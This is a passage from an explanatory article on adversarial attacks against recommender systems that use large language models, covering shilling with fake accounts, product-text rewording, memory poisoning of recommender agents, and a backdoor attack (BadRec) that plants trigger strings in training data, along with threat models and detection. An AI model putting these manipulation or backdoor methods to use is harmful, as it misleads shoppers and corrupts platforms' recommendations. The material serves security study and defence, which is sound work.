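# Adversarial attacks on recommender systems that use large language models: the threat model and how it differs from earlier attacks

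## What is an LLM-empowered recommender system?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few items a particular person seems likely to want, such as videos, films or headphones. Shops, streaming services and social networks depend on these systems. Because a high place on the list brings sales or attention, some people try to manipulate it. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters what the system learns from or reads so that it recommends the wrong thing. Attacks on older recommenders mostly work through ratings and clicks. Some newer recommenders leave part of the choice to a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and attackers can also manipulate these systems by altering text.

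In the strict sense, an LLM-empowered recommender system uses an LLM to produce or rank recommendations from a text prompt, whereas a conventional recommender does not take sentences as input.

### How a conventional recommender scores an item

*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The system gives every user and item an ID and stores a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for each ID. To score an item for a user, it compares their two vectors, most simply by taking the inner product, which multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results. For example, a film with the vector (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for a user with the vector (0.9, 0.1), while a film with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18 for the same user. The system scores all the candidates this way, sorts them and shows the top k, where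 k is the length of the recommendation list.

The numbers come from training on past behaviour. One common training rule takes a user u, an item i⁺ that the user clicked and an item i⁻ that the user did not, and adjusts the vectors so as to reduce

−log σ(f(u, i⁺) − f(u, i⁻)),

where f is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the clicked item's score pulls ahead of the other's. After many such adjustments, users who clicked on similar things tend to have similar vectors, and so they get similar recommendations.

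In this pure form, the system does not use the text on the product page, so a seller can't change the score by rewriting a title. An attacker has to change the ratings or clicks, typically with fake accounts. Many real systems, however, also use features computed from descriptions or images.

### From a user history to an answer

*TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the early LLM-empowered recommenders. To predict whether a user will like a film, the platform looks up the films the user has rated and sorts them into likes and dislikes, counting any rating above three as a like. It then inserts the titles into a fixed text called the prompt template. In the worked example, the prompt lists *The Godfather* as liked and *Star Wars* as disliked, and asks whether the user will enjoy *Iron Man*, yes or no. The LLM reads the whole prompt and produces the next word, "No".

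An LLM computes a probability for each possible next word, so a platform can use the probability of "Yes" as a score, repeat the prompt with other films and sort them by score. The model relies on what it learned about *Iron Man* in training and on the words in the prompt, rather than on a vector fitted to people's ratings of the film. Changing the prompt can therefore change the answer without any retraining.

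This design is attractive because it needs little data. Bao and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, an open LLM from 2023 with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on a handful of film ratings written as prompts. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the system scores a liked film above a disliked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. After 64 examples, the tuned model reached 67%, while the conventional models they tried stayed between 50% and 52% with the same examples. The comparison favors the LLM, since a conventional recommender can learn almost nothing from 64 ratings and would normally have millions. Without tuning, the LLMs available in 2023 did about as well as guessing, and ChatGPT either declined to answer or always answered yes.

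A year earlier, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) had built P5, short for "Pretrain, Personalized Prompt & Predict Paradigm". P5 turns several recommendation tasks, such as predicting a star rating or the next purchase, into text prompts for a single model. The model is small by present standards, with 61 million parameters in one version and 223 million in the other. P5 prompts can identify items by number or by title. The running example in *CheatAgent* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a P5 prompt about "User_637" that contains no titles. The user's history is a string of item numbers running from item_1009 to item_4045, and the correct answer is item_1072. Another P5 prompt identifies the user by number but gives the candidate item's title. A seller might influence this second kind of prompt, but not the first, by rewording a title. Someone who could add an item to the user's history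 might still change the answer to the first kind.

### Four designs

Researchers use "LLM-empowered" more loosely than the strict definition allows. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, divides the field into systems where the LLM makes the recommendation and systems where it assists a conventional model. A finer division into four is more useful for security, because an attacker's text takes a different route through each type of system.

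P5 and TALLRec use the LLM itself as the recommender. The user's history and often the candidate items go into a prompt, and the model outputs a recommendation or a score for one. This takes a lot of computation. A yes-or-no prompt covers a single item, so ranking a catalogue of a million items would take a million prompts. In practice, a system that needs less computation has to narrow down the items first.

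**The LLM as a text encoder or helper.** Here a conventional model still ranks the items, and the LLM improves its inputs. It may turn a product description into a vector, summarise a user's tastes or fill in missing attributes. When the LLM outputs only a vector, item text, including any hidden instruction, can affect the ranking only through that vector.

With a **shopping assistant**, a customer asks a question in ordinary language. The system searches for relevant products and puts their titles, descriptions, reviews and perhaps web pages into the prompt. The LLM then writes an answer that recommends some of the products. Fetching documents and placing them in the prompt is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Strangers wrote much of the text that the model uses to choose what to recommend.

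Wang and colleagues describe an **agent** as an LLM that keeps a memory of the user, uses outside tools and search, and revises its decision over several steps. Some agents can also take actions, such as placing an order. Text that gets into an agent's memory can affect recommendations long after the page it came from has changed.

The boundary between assistant and agent is blurring, as the largest shopping assistant now shows.

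### What runs at scale in 2026

Wang and colleagues name three systems in industrial use: HLLM from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; OneRec from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform; and Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The companies themselves confirm that all three have served real users. But the systems are very different, and only Rufus clearly works by reading text and replying in text.

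*HLLM* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a text encoder that uses one LLM to compress each item's description into a vector and a second to predict the next item's vector from those of past items. The paper explains that it avoids writing user histories out as text because they become very long, and the computation in the model's attention step grows with the square of the length. Recommending a single item in words also takes several passes through the model. In a live test, ByteDance fed stored vectors into its existing ranking model, and its key metrics rose by 0.705%. This is good evidence that the encoder design works in production, but it does not show how much of ByteDance's traffic depends on the design today.

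OneRec has firmer deployment figures. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou tested it in its two main video feeds, which have 400 million daily users, and then extended it to about 25% of requests. It handles all requests in the company's local-services business. Kuaishou's advertising platform also runs a generative recommender. The version described in *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) has a backbone of 0.16 billion parameters, less than a fortieth the size of TALLRec's, and responds in under a tenth of a second. These systems produce output piece by piece, as a language model does, but the pieces are codes that stand for items (three levels of code per item in the advertising system). They are LLM-empowered only in a loose sense, and it is not obvious how an attack that works by rewording a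 prompt would affect them.

LLM-based recommenders have not displaced the older approach of scoring candidates. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a ranking model, now fully deployed in Kuaishou's recommendation app, that scores 3,000 candidates against 12,000 of a user's past actions on every request, with a target of 25 milliseconds. That would be hard to do by writing all the data into a prompt.

Amazon launched its assistant Rufus in February 2024 and says it helped more than 300 million customers in 2025. In May 2026 the company replaced it with Alexa for Shopping, which builds on Rufus. Customers previously had to click an icon to reach the assistant. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the main search bar now answers some queries by default with LLM-written comparisons or suggestions. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon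 blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) gives the latest count, more than 400 million customers in twelve months. This is Amazon's own figure and includes anyone who used the assistant even once, so it is not comparable to Kuaishou's 400 million *daily* users.

Amazon says the assistant draws on its product catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and the web. Sellers, shoppers and website owners wrote most of this material. The assistant can now also act for customers. According to Amazon's feature page, *Rufus*, it can run recurring tasks that add products to the cart, and it can buy an item with the customer's default payment method once the price falls to a chosen level. A manipulated recommendation could in principle lead to a purchase.

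Independent shopping agents, which work across many stores, seem to be much less used so far. Constantin reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that few customers do much shopping through them. Jassy has an interest in saying so, since Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site about a month before. But Meta says shopping is already the top use of Muse.

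None of the three deployments that Wang and colleagues name is of the P5 or TALLRec type, in which the LLM produces rankings on its own from a user history written out as text. But research into attacks began with that type.

### The first attacks, and how to measure them

An inference-time attack, also called evasion, changes only the input a trained model receives when it makes recommendations. A poisoning attack changes the data used to train the model. Prompt injection adds text to material the model processes so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It usually happens at inference time, but many inference-time attacks don't involve it. For example, a seller might replace a word in an item's title with a synonym that makes the model more likely to recommend the item.

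Research on the security of these systems dates from 2024. In February, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to attack such systems. In August, at the KDD data-mining conference, Ning and colleagues described their work as the first to investigate the safety vulnerability of LLM-empowered recommenders. Conference papers take months to appear, so the two groups may well have worked without knowing of each other. Zhang and colleagues altered product titles to get chosen items recommended more often, which is a promotion attack. Ning and colleagues inserted words into the prompt template or items into the user history to make recommendations worse in general, which is an untargeted attack. Both are inference-time attacks, and both groups ran them on research models and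 datasets rather than on a live service.

The studies report different numbers because their attacks have different aims. An untargeted attack succeeds when it lowers accuracy, which has two standard measures.

The hit ratio, HR@k, is the share of cases in which the item of interest appears in the top k. If researchers hide the last purchase of each of 1,000 users and the system puts it in the top ten for 80 of them, HR@10 is 0.08.

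NDCG@k also accounts for position. When each user has one correct item, that item scores 1/log₂(r + 1) if its rank r is within the top k and 0 otherwise, and NDCG@k is the average score over users. If two users' correct items are at ranks 1 and 3, their scores are 1 and 0.5, so NDCG@10 is 0.75, while HR@10 is 1.

The natural measure for promotion attacks is the exposure rate, the share of users who see a given item in their top-k list. Zhang and colleagues set k at 50. Before any attack, their target items among sports products had an average exposure rate of 0.00282, or about 3 users in 1,000. An attack could triple that rate and still leave the item out of more than 99% of users' lists. A percentage increase in exposure therefore means little without the starting rate.

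## How are conventional recommenders attacked?

The usual attack on a conventional recommender is shilling, in which someone creates fake users whose ratings or clicks move an item up or down other people's recommendation lists. Lam and Riedl (2004) noted in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* that Amazon had already found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice. In one case from 2002, Amazon recommended a sex manual for gay men to customers who looked at a spiritual guide by a Christian evangelist.

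A promotion attack of this kind has four steps:

1. The attacker registers a number of accounts.
2. Each account rates some ordinary products, known as filler items, so that it looks like a real customer.
3. Each account gives the target item the highest rating.
4. The attacker waits for the platform to retrain its model on data that now include the fake ratings.

To push an item down, the accounts give it the lowest rating instead. Both versions are poisoning attacks.

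### A worked example

Suppose that each user and each item has a vector of just one number, u for the user and v for the item, and that the predicted rating is u × v. To keep the example simple, hold the users' numbers fixed. The platform then chooses the v that minimises

Σ(r − u·v)² + λv²,

where r is a rating the item has received and the sum runs over everyone who rated it. The first part measures the prediction errors. The second keeps v close to zero when there are few ratings to go on. Setting the derivative to zero gives

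v = Σ(r·u) / (Σu² + λ).

If λ = 1 and two real users with u = 1 both rate the item 2, then v = (2 + 2) / (2 + 1) ≈ 1.33. Adding two fake users with u = 1 who rate it 5 raises v to (2 + 2 + 5 + 5) / (4 + 1) = 2.8. The real users' ratings haven't changed, but the predicted score for any user with u = 1 has more than doubled.

Nothing changes until the platform refits the model. Until then the fake ratings sit in the database, and the system goes on using 1.33.

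The filler items disguise the fake accounts and also affect whether the attack works. In a real system, the platform fits the fake users' vectors too, using everything those accounts have rated. If the filler ratings had left the fake users with u = 0, their top ratings would have added nothing to either sum, and v would have stayed at 1.33. The attacker therefore needs filler ratings that resemble those of the target customers.

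Fake users have much less effect on popular items. If 100 real users with u = 1 had rated the item 2, v would be 200/101 = 1.98, and the same two fake users would raise it only to 210/103 = 2.04.

### What the fake accounts rate

The early studies attacked older, nearest-neighbour recommenders, which compare people's ratings directly instead of learning vectors. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 1. Alice's closest match among seven real users has rated Eve's book 0, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. Eve then adds an account that copies Alice's ratings exactly and gives the book a 1. This account is now Alice's closest match, so the prediction changes to 1.

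Eve would rarely know Alice's ratings, so in practice she has to guess them. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) defines the main variants of such attacks.

| Variant | How the accounts rate other items | What the attacker must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Scores scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
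| Average | Scores around each item's own average | The average for each item rated |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for best-sellers, random scores for the rest | Which products are popular |
| Segment | Top scores for a chosen group's favourites, usually the lowest score for the rest | What that group likes |

A bandwagon attacker in 2005 might have given top scores to *The Da Vinci Code* because so many real customers had rated it. The author of a children's fantasy book would do better with a segment attack that gives top scores to *Harry Potter*.

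Lam and Riedl tested the random and average variants on about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They promoted 22 films at once. Before the attack, users had a mean of 0.57 of these films in their top 40 recommendations. The mean rose to about 11 with 100 fake accounts of the average type. With 25 accounts, it rose to about 8 for the average type and about 5 for the random type.

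These results are for a user-based system, which looks for similar people. An item-based system held up much better. It looks for items that the same people rated in similar ways, then relies on Alice's own ratings of those items. Even after the strongest promotion attack, users had on average fewer than one of the 22 films in their top 40. One attempt to demote the films using random accounts more than tripled how often the system recommended them, and Lam and Riedl were not sure why.

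The segment attack gets around this defence. The fake accounts give high scores to the target and the group's favourites and low scores to everything else, so the target's ratings come to resemble the favourites' ratings. Mobasher and colleagues found this attack highly successful against an item-based system, where the average and bandwagon attacks had done poorly.

Researchers usually allow the attacker fake accounts equal to between 1% and 5% of the real users. Lam and Riedl's 100 accounts came to 1.3%. For a shop with 100 million customers, even 1% would be a million accounts. The share of all users may be the wrong measure, though. As in the worked example, the number of real ratings matters most for a little-known product. Lam and Riedl found that on the user-based system the films with the fewest ratings gained most, and new products start with no ratings. Because a MovieLens user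 had long suspected that people were shilling new films there, Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it, but they found none.

### Learning from the system's answers

The variants above follow a fixed recipe regardless of how the system responds. Around 2020, researchers began to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a reward. In these attacks, the program chooses the items in a fake user's history and earns a reward when the target's position improves. The attacker has only black-box access, meaning they can query the system but can't see its parameters. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early attack of this type.

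*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents KGAttack, which uses public facts about items, such as a film's director or genre, to build fake users' histories. Each history starts with the target item. The program picks an item already in the history, gathers others that share attributes with it, adds one of them and repeats, typically until the history has 16 items. After every three fake users, it checks the recommendations to 50 "spy" accounts. Its reward is the share of those accounts with the target in their top 20. With a limit of 75 fake users, the program gets 25 rounds of feedback.

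Chen and colleagues compared the attacks on three datasets, using 500 ordinary users as the test group. The figures are hit ratios (HR@20) for the target item.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M (films) | Book-Crossing (books) | Last.FM (music) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target plus random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

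Learning clearly helps, but the extra facts about items add little on two of the three datasets. The absolute numbers look more alarming than they should because, to save computation, the system ranked the target against only about 100 randomly chosen items rather than the whole catalogue. A random order would already give a top-20 hit ratio of around 0.2. Reaching the top 20 would be far harder in a catalogue of many thousands of items.

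CopyAttack, introduced in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020), copies real users' histories because detectors can often distinguish invented profiles from real ones. It selects users of another site who have rated the target film, trims each history to a stretch around that film, and recreates it on the site under attack. With 30 histories from the film site Flixster, it raised the target films' HR@20 on MovieLens data from 0.038 to 0.260. With Netflix histories and a larger MovieLens dataset, it raised HR@20 from 0.046 to 0.270. Fan and colleagues ranked each target film against 100 sampled items, so these increases moved the films from well below chance to slightly above it. Real histories can still be conspicuous, since the ones copied from Flixster averaged 695 films, while the average user in the target data had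 about 23.

Neither CopyAttack nor the KGAttack results in the table involved retraining, so the rule that nothing changes until the model is retrained has exceptions. The target in both cases was PinSage, a recommender that computes a user's or item's vector from its neighbours in a graph of who interacted with what. A new fake user adds links to the graph, which can immediately shift the vectors even though the model's parameters stay the same. Chen and colleagues also tested KGAttack on two recommenders that did need retraining, and it beat nearly all the alternatives there too.

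Attackers get slow feedback from a recommender that must be retrained to take in new data. If a platform retrained once a night, KGAttack's 25 rounds would take 25 nights. Attackers can avoid this delay by developing the attack on a substitute model. The attack in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) learns on a simulated recommender and estimates the effect of the added data instead of retraining each time. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a similar approach using a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to imitate the target system. The surrogate predicts how each fake user would score the items, and the attacker uses these scores to decide which items that user should rate.

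### Detecting fake accounts

The crudest attacks are easy to catch. Lam and Riedl had their fake users rate all 3,404 films in the dataset, and they point out that an operator could find such accounts by looking for implausible numbers of ratings. Monitoring the system's overall accuracy is less useful, because an attack on a few items leaves most predictions unchanged. None of Lam and Riedl's attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale.

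Detectors tend to look at the accounts. Fake accounts created by the same method often resemble one another more than real customers' accounts do, so a platform can group accounts by similarity and ignore the ratings from a suspicious cluster. Burke and colleagues explain that identifying individual fake accounts matters because the platform can then delete them. If the platform knows only that its recommendations have become biased, it may be unable to tell which accounts caused the bias.

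A platform can also slow attackers down by limiting how fast an account may add ratings, which favours attacks that use few accounts and short rating histories. Other defences make training more resistant to attack. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes some methods that learn how far to trust each training record and others that add information such as text or images to the ratings. However, sellers can write misleading descriptions, which Burke and colleagues compared in 2005 to web pages stuffed with false keywords to fool search engines.

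More recently, defenders have started using LLMs. Wang and colleagues describe LoRec, which uses an LLM to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. The LLM's general knowledge is meant to help it recognise attacks that no one has labelled before, but attackers can use the same knowledge.

### Agent4SR: an LLM writes the fake customers

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, built Agent4SR, in which LLM agents pose as customers. The attacker doesn't need the site's ratings data. The LLM, GPT-4o-mini, starts from basic facts such as the target item's title and category, and invents a person who would like it, with an age, an occupation, interests and rating habits. The program uses a second prompt to check whether this person would prefer the target, and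 tries again if not. The LLM then picks a varied set of these invented people.

Each fake customer goes through batches of products the site displays, chooses some that suit its character, and rates and reviews them. A memory of its most recent and most relevant past reviews keeps its behaviour consistent.

The reviews are also part of the attack. When the agent reviews another product, it mentions features that the product shares with the target. If the target is a computer screen, for instance, a review of a game controller might stress that the controller is an immersive peripheral. A recommender that learns from reviews may then connect the two products and suggest the screen to people who liked the controller.

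Gu and colleagues tested Agent4SR on three sets of Amazon data (books, car products and pet supplies) with between 880 and 3,441 real users each. They added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, or about 172 for books. Two of the four target systems used only ratings, and the other two also used reviews. Agent4SR had the highest HR@10 (the share of users with the target item in their top ten) in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, but the margins varied a lot. On one ratings-only system, its HR@10 for books was 18.91%, against 18.86% for the segment attack. For car products it reached 6.2% against 3.2%, and for pet supplies it did worse, with 9.3% against 11.6%.

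The systems that used reviews were harder to attack, and Agent4SR's hit ratio on them ranged from 0.3% to 2.7%. Its written reviews seemed to help the attack, at least on one of these systems, where the hit ratio for books fell from 1.12% to 0.72% when Gu and colleagues replaced them with random vectors. The result tables have no row for the unattacked system, so they are better for comparing Agent4SR with other attacks than for measuring how much it raised the hit ratio.

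The evidence that Agent4SR's accounts are hard to detect is suggestive but incomplete. Gu and colleagues ran two detectors, and both did worst at finding these accounts. But the detectors mainly examine ratings, and they did not test whether a platform could spot the accounts from their LLM-written reviews, which might be the easiest clue.

In Agent4SR, the attacker uses an LLM to make an old attack easier to disguise, but none of the four targets uses one to choose recommendations. In CheatAgent, developed by Ning and colleagues, one LLM chooses the insertions and another makes the recommendation. Ning and colleagues chose an LLM as the attacker because they considered reinforcement-learning programs like PoisonRec, KGAttack and CopyAttack poor at handling text. An attacker can also target an LLM without using one, as when a seller rewrites a product title by hand to sway a shopping assistant.

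## Who is the attacker, and what can they see and change?

A seller who rewords a product title, an engineer who edits the platform's prompt template and a stranger who posts a fake review can all influence an LLM-based recommender, but they differ greatly in what they can see and change. Security researchers describe each attacker with a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and the limits they must stay within. Experimental results apply to a real service only to the extent that these assumptions hold there.

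### Goals and limits

Most attackers in this literature are sellers who want the system to recommend their products more often. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of this standard threat model. The attacker's main goal is to raise the share of users who have the target item in their top-k list, counting only users who have not yet interacted with the item. The secondary goal is to go unnoticed.

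A seller could also gain by pushing a rival's product down. This is harder through item text, because sellers can't normally edit each other's listings, so they would have to use reviews, web pages or fake accounts. None of the main studies of LLM-empowered recommenders discussed here has demotion as its goal. Successful promotion has some of the same effect, though, because the promoted item can displace a rival's product from a list of limited length.

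CheatAgent, the attack by Ning and colleagues, aims to make recommendations worse for everyone. It is less obvious who would want this, though a competing platform or a vandal might. Other attackers want information. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), a platform puts a few real users' histories into its prompt as worked examples, and the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's history is among them.

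Every study also limits the attacker, usually in how much text they may change or how many fake accounts they may create. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called PUDA that rewrites item titles and adds fake users. For beauty products, a new title should score at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the original and at least 0.7 for word overlap. Word overlap is the number of words the titles share divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

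The program can accept a title that breaks this limit, because it uses the best one it has found when it runs out of attempts. One published example changes "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The two titles share 5 of 11 distinct words, an overlap of about 0.45. A customer would probably see nothing wrong with the new title, which suggests that word overlap is a poor measure of whether people notice a change.

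Researchers disagree more sharply about how many fake accounts are realistic. Zhao and colleagues allow fake accounts equal to 2% of the number of real users, or about 805 for their beauty data. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, consider even 0.1% impractically expensive and rule out fake users altogether. Their attack, TextSimu, only rewrites item text.

### Who writes the prompt?

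Suppose that a customer asks a shop's assistant for waterproof headphones for running. The prompt that reaches the LLM might contain the following parts.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Who can write it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template | An instruction to recommend three products and explain the choice | The platform, or an insider |
| Memory | The customer runs three times a week and likes small brands | The assistant, from earlier conversations, or anyone who can get an instruction stored |
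| User history | Running shoes, a water bottle, a phone case | The customer, or someone who controls the account |
| Request | Waterproof headphones under $80 | The customer |
| Titles and descriptions | "Sealed sports headphones, 12-hour battery" | Sellers |
| Reviews | "Survived a month of rain" | Customers, real or fake |
| Retrieved page | A blog's ranking of sports headphones | The site's owner, and sometimes people who comment there |
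| Tool output | Price, stock and delivery date | Companies that supply the data |

The platform fully controls only the template. All the other text comes wholly or partly from people outside the company, and the LLM receives everything as one sequence of words.

Sellers write more of the prompt than the table shows. The customer decides which products are in the history, but sellers wrote their titles. If the platform looks up the current title each time it builds a prompt, the company that sold the running shoes last year can still change a few words in this customer's prompt. Studies of promotion attacks usually let the seller alter only the text of the candidate item.

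Some studies restrict the seller further. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu et al., 2025) studies recommender agents that keep a memory for each item. Its attack, DrunkAgent, changes only the product description. It leaves the title alone because the title is short and customers see it often, so a small change there is easier to spot. In *VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou et al., 2026), the attacker can edit the description, subject to the platform's usual review, but not the title, category or tags. The paper also rules out fake reviews, so that any effect must come from the description and a small number of fake accounts.

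An account's history normally appears only in that account's own prompt. Fake customers therefore can't affect what anyone else sees until the platform trains on their purchases, just as with most conventional recommenders. Some of the systems that Hao and colleagues attack are exceptions because they update an item's memory after each interaction. A fake customer's purchase can change that memory, which then goes into real customers' prompts.

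Training data is not part of the prompt, but it shapes how the model responds to one. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, show how an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the model reads a certain trigger. Their attack, BadRec, has three steps:

1. The attacker adds the trigger, such as a short string of characters, to several item titles.
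2. Fake users with ordinary histories choose those items.
3. The platform trains on these records and the model learns to recommend whatever carries the trigger.

When fake records made up 1% of the training data for one recommender, the model recommended the item with the trigger in 96% to 100% of test cases, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. For TALLRec, the attackers altered one of 16 training examples, or about 6%.

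Ning, Fan and Li imagine an engineer at a large shop who plants the trigger and sells it to retailers. They also point to small companies that pay someone else to train their model. But a seller with several products and enough fake accounts could in principle create the same records from outside, if the platform trains on them without filtering.

### The attacker's goal as a formula

Ning and colleagues write the prompt as

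X = [P; u; V],

where P is the template, u identifies the user and V is the user's history. The semicolons mean that the system joins the parts into one text. An assistant's prompt has more parts, but the same notation extends to them. In DrunkAgent, for example, the prompt consists of the template, the user's memory, the features of past items and the features of the candidates.

The attacker in CheatAgent wants the model to miss the right answer. Let Y be the item that the user really chose next. The model produces it in small pieces of text called tokens, Y₁, Y₂ and so on up to Yₙ, and the recommendation loss is

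L(X, Y) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Yₜ | X, Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. An attack that cuts the probability to 0.1 raises the loss to about 2.30.

The untargeted attacker looks for

δ* = arg max L(X̂, Y), subject to ‖X̂ − X‖₀ ≤ Δ.

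Here δ denotes the inserted words or items, X the original prompt, and X̂ the prompt after the insertion. The "arg max" means that the attacker chooses the δ that maximizes the loss. The expression ‖X̂ − X‖₀ counts the differences between the two prompts, and Δ is the maximum number allowed. With Δ = 3, the attacker can insert up to three words into the template or three items into the history.

In Ning and colleagues' procedure, Δ is the number of places where the attacker inserts something. They describe this count as the Hamming distance, but that is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. A single word inserted near the start would make the Hamming distance very large, because everything after it moves along by one place.

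The formula also implicitly requires the attacker to know Y, the user's next purchase. Researchers can take this from their dataset, but an outsider would have to guess it.

A seller has a different problem. They can't tailor their text to each customer, so they need one version that works well on average. In a slightly simplified form, the objective that Zhang and colleagues use is

t* = arg max (1/|U|) Σ f(Xᵤ(t)).

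In this formula, t is a possible text for the target item and t* is the best one. U is the set of users the seller wants to reach, |U| is the number of users in it, and the sum runs over all of them. Xᵤ(t) is user u's prompt with t replacing the item's original text and the template and history unchanged. The recommender's score is f, such as the probability of "Yes" in TALLRec.

A higher average score doesn't guarantee that more people see the item. Suppose an item needs a score of 0.6 to get into the list and, with its original title, it scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for three users. The average is 0.4, and one user sees the item. If a new title scores 0.5 for all three, the average rises to 0.5, but nobody sees the item. Hao and colleagues therefore define the attacker's goal as the share of real users who have the target item in their top k recommendations.

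### How much the attacker knows

Nearly all these studies describe their attacker as having black-box access, but they mean quite different things by it.

At one extreme, the attacker has full, or white-box, access and can inspect the model's parameters. They can calculate how a small change to each input token would affect the output, and use this to search for the most effective text. An attacker might have this access if a shop ran an open model without modifying it. But knowing more doesn't always help. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways to promote a product in a simulated shopping assistant, including three that relied on full access. Those three had the best possible conditions, because their text was optimised against the same model that the assistant used, but each got the product into the assistant's three recommendations less than 2%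 of the time.

The attackers in CheatAgent and in Zhang and colleagues' study can't see the model's parameters, but they can see its numerical outputs, which is a big advantage over seeing only the final list of recommendations. If a new title raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.35, the attacker knows to try similar changes. An attacker who sees only the list learns nothing from the new title unless it moves the item into the list.

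Real customers normally see only the list of recommendations. Zhao et al. and Hao et al. both limit the attacker to the same view, and the membership inference study calls such access "the most strict and realistic scenario". In VirusCascade, the attacker also can't see how the system updates its memories, even for the fake accounts they control. The attacker can read public product pages and check what the system recommends to those accounts.

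An attacker can also work without querying the target. DrunkAgent develops its text on a surrogate built with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model, and then uses that text against recommenders that run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are much less capable than those of 2026. Yin and colleagues include an attack that uses a fixed instruction and needs no access to any model.

The number of queries matters because a seller's experiments leave traces. In Zhang and colleagues' study, TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms, needed an average of 84 to 104 queries per title. These take very little time in a laboratory, but on a live shop each one could mean editing the public listing and waiting for the system to read it. At one edit a day, that would take about three months, and the constant changes might attract attention. The seller would also need other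 people's histories to calculate an average over users, though reviews make some of these public.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the template, so their attack uses an LLM to infer a likely one from examples of what users chose next. They also assume that the attacker sees only 20% of the real interactions, because many customers leave no public record of what they bought.

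Some attackers know a lot about the victim but little about the system. In *The Like Trap* (2026), an LLM agent browses a social media feed on a person's behalf and reacts to posts. The attacker has read that person's profile but need not know which model the agent uses. They add a set of posts once, hoping that the agent will like one and that the feed will then show more of them. Because the LLM reads the recommendations, the attack reaches the recommender through the agent's likes.

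The table sets out the main attacks on recommenders themselves.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker can see | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheatAgent, Ning and colleagues | Worse recommendations | Output probabilities | Template or user history | Inference |
| Title rewording, Zhang and colleagues | Promotion | Numerical outputs | Item title | Inference |
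| TextSimu, Wang and colleagues | Promotion | Popular items and some recommendation results | Item text | Inference |
| DrunkAgent, Yang and colleagues | Promotion | Public data and a surrogate | Item description | When the agent updates its memory, then inference |
| BadRec, Ning and colleagues | Promotion | No view of the model needed | Item titles and fake users | Training, then inference when the trigger appears |
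| PUDA, Zhao and colleagues | Promotion | Recommendation lists and part of the interaction data | Item title and fake users | After retraining |
| VirusCascade, Hao and colleagues | Promotion | Public pages and its own accounts' lists | Item description and fake users | When agents update their memories, then inference |
| Seven attacks retested by Yin and colleagues | Promotion | From nothing to full access, depending on the attack | Product text | Inference |

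### Is it realistic to attack the template?

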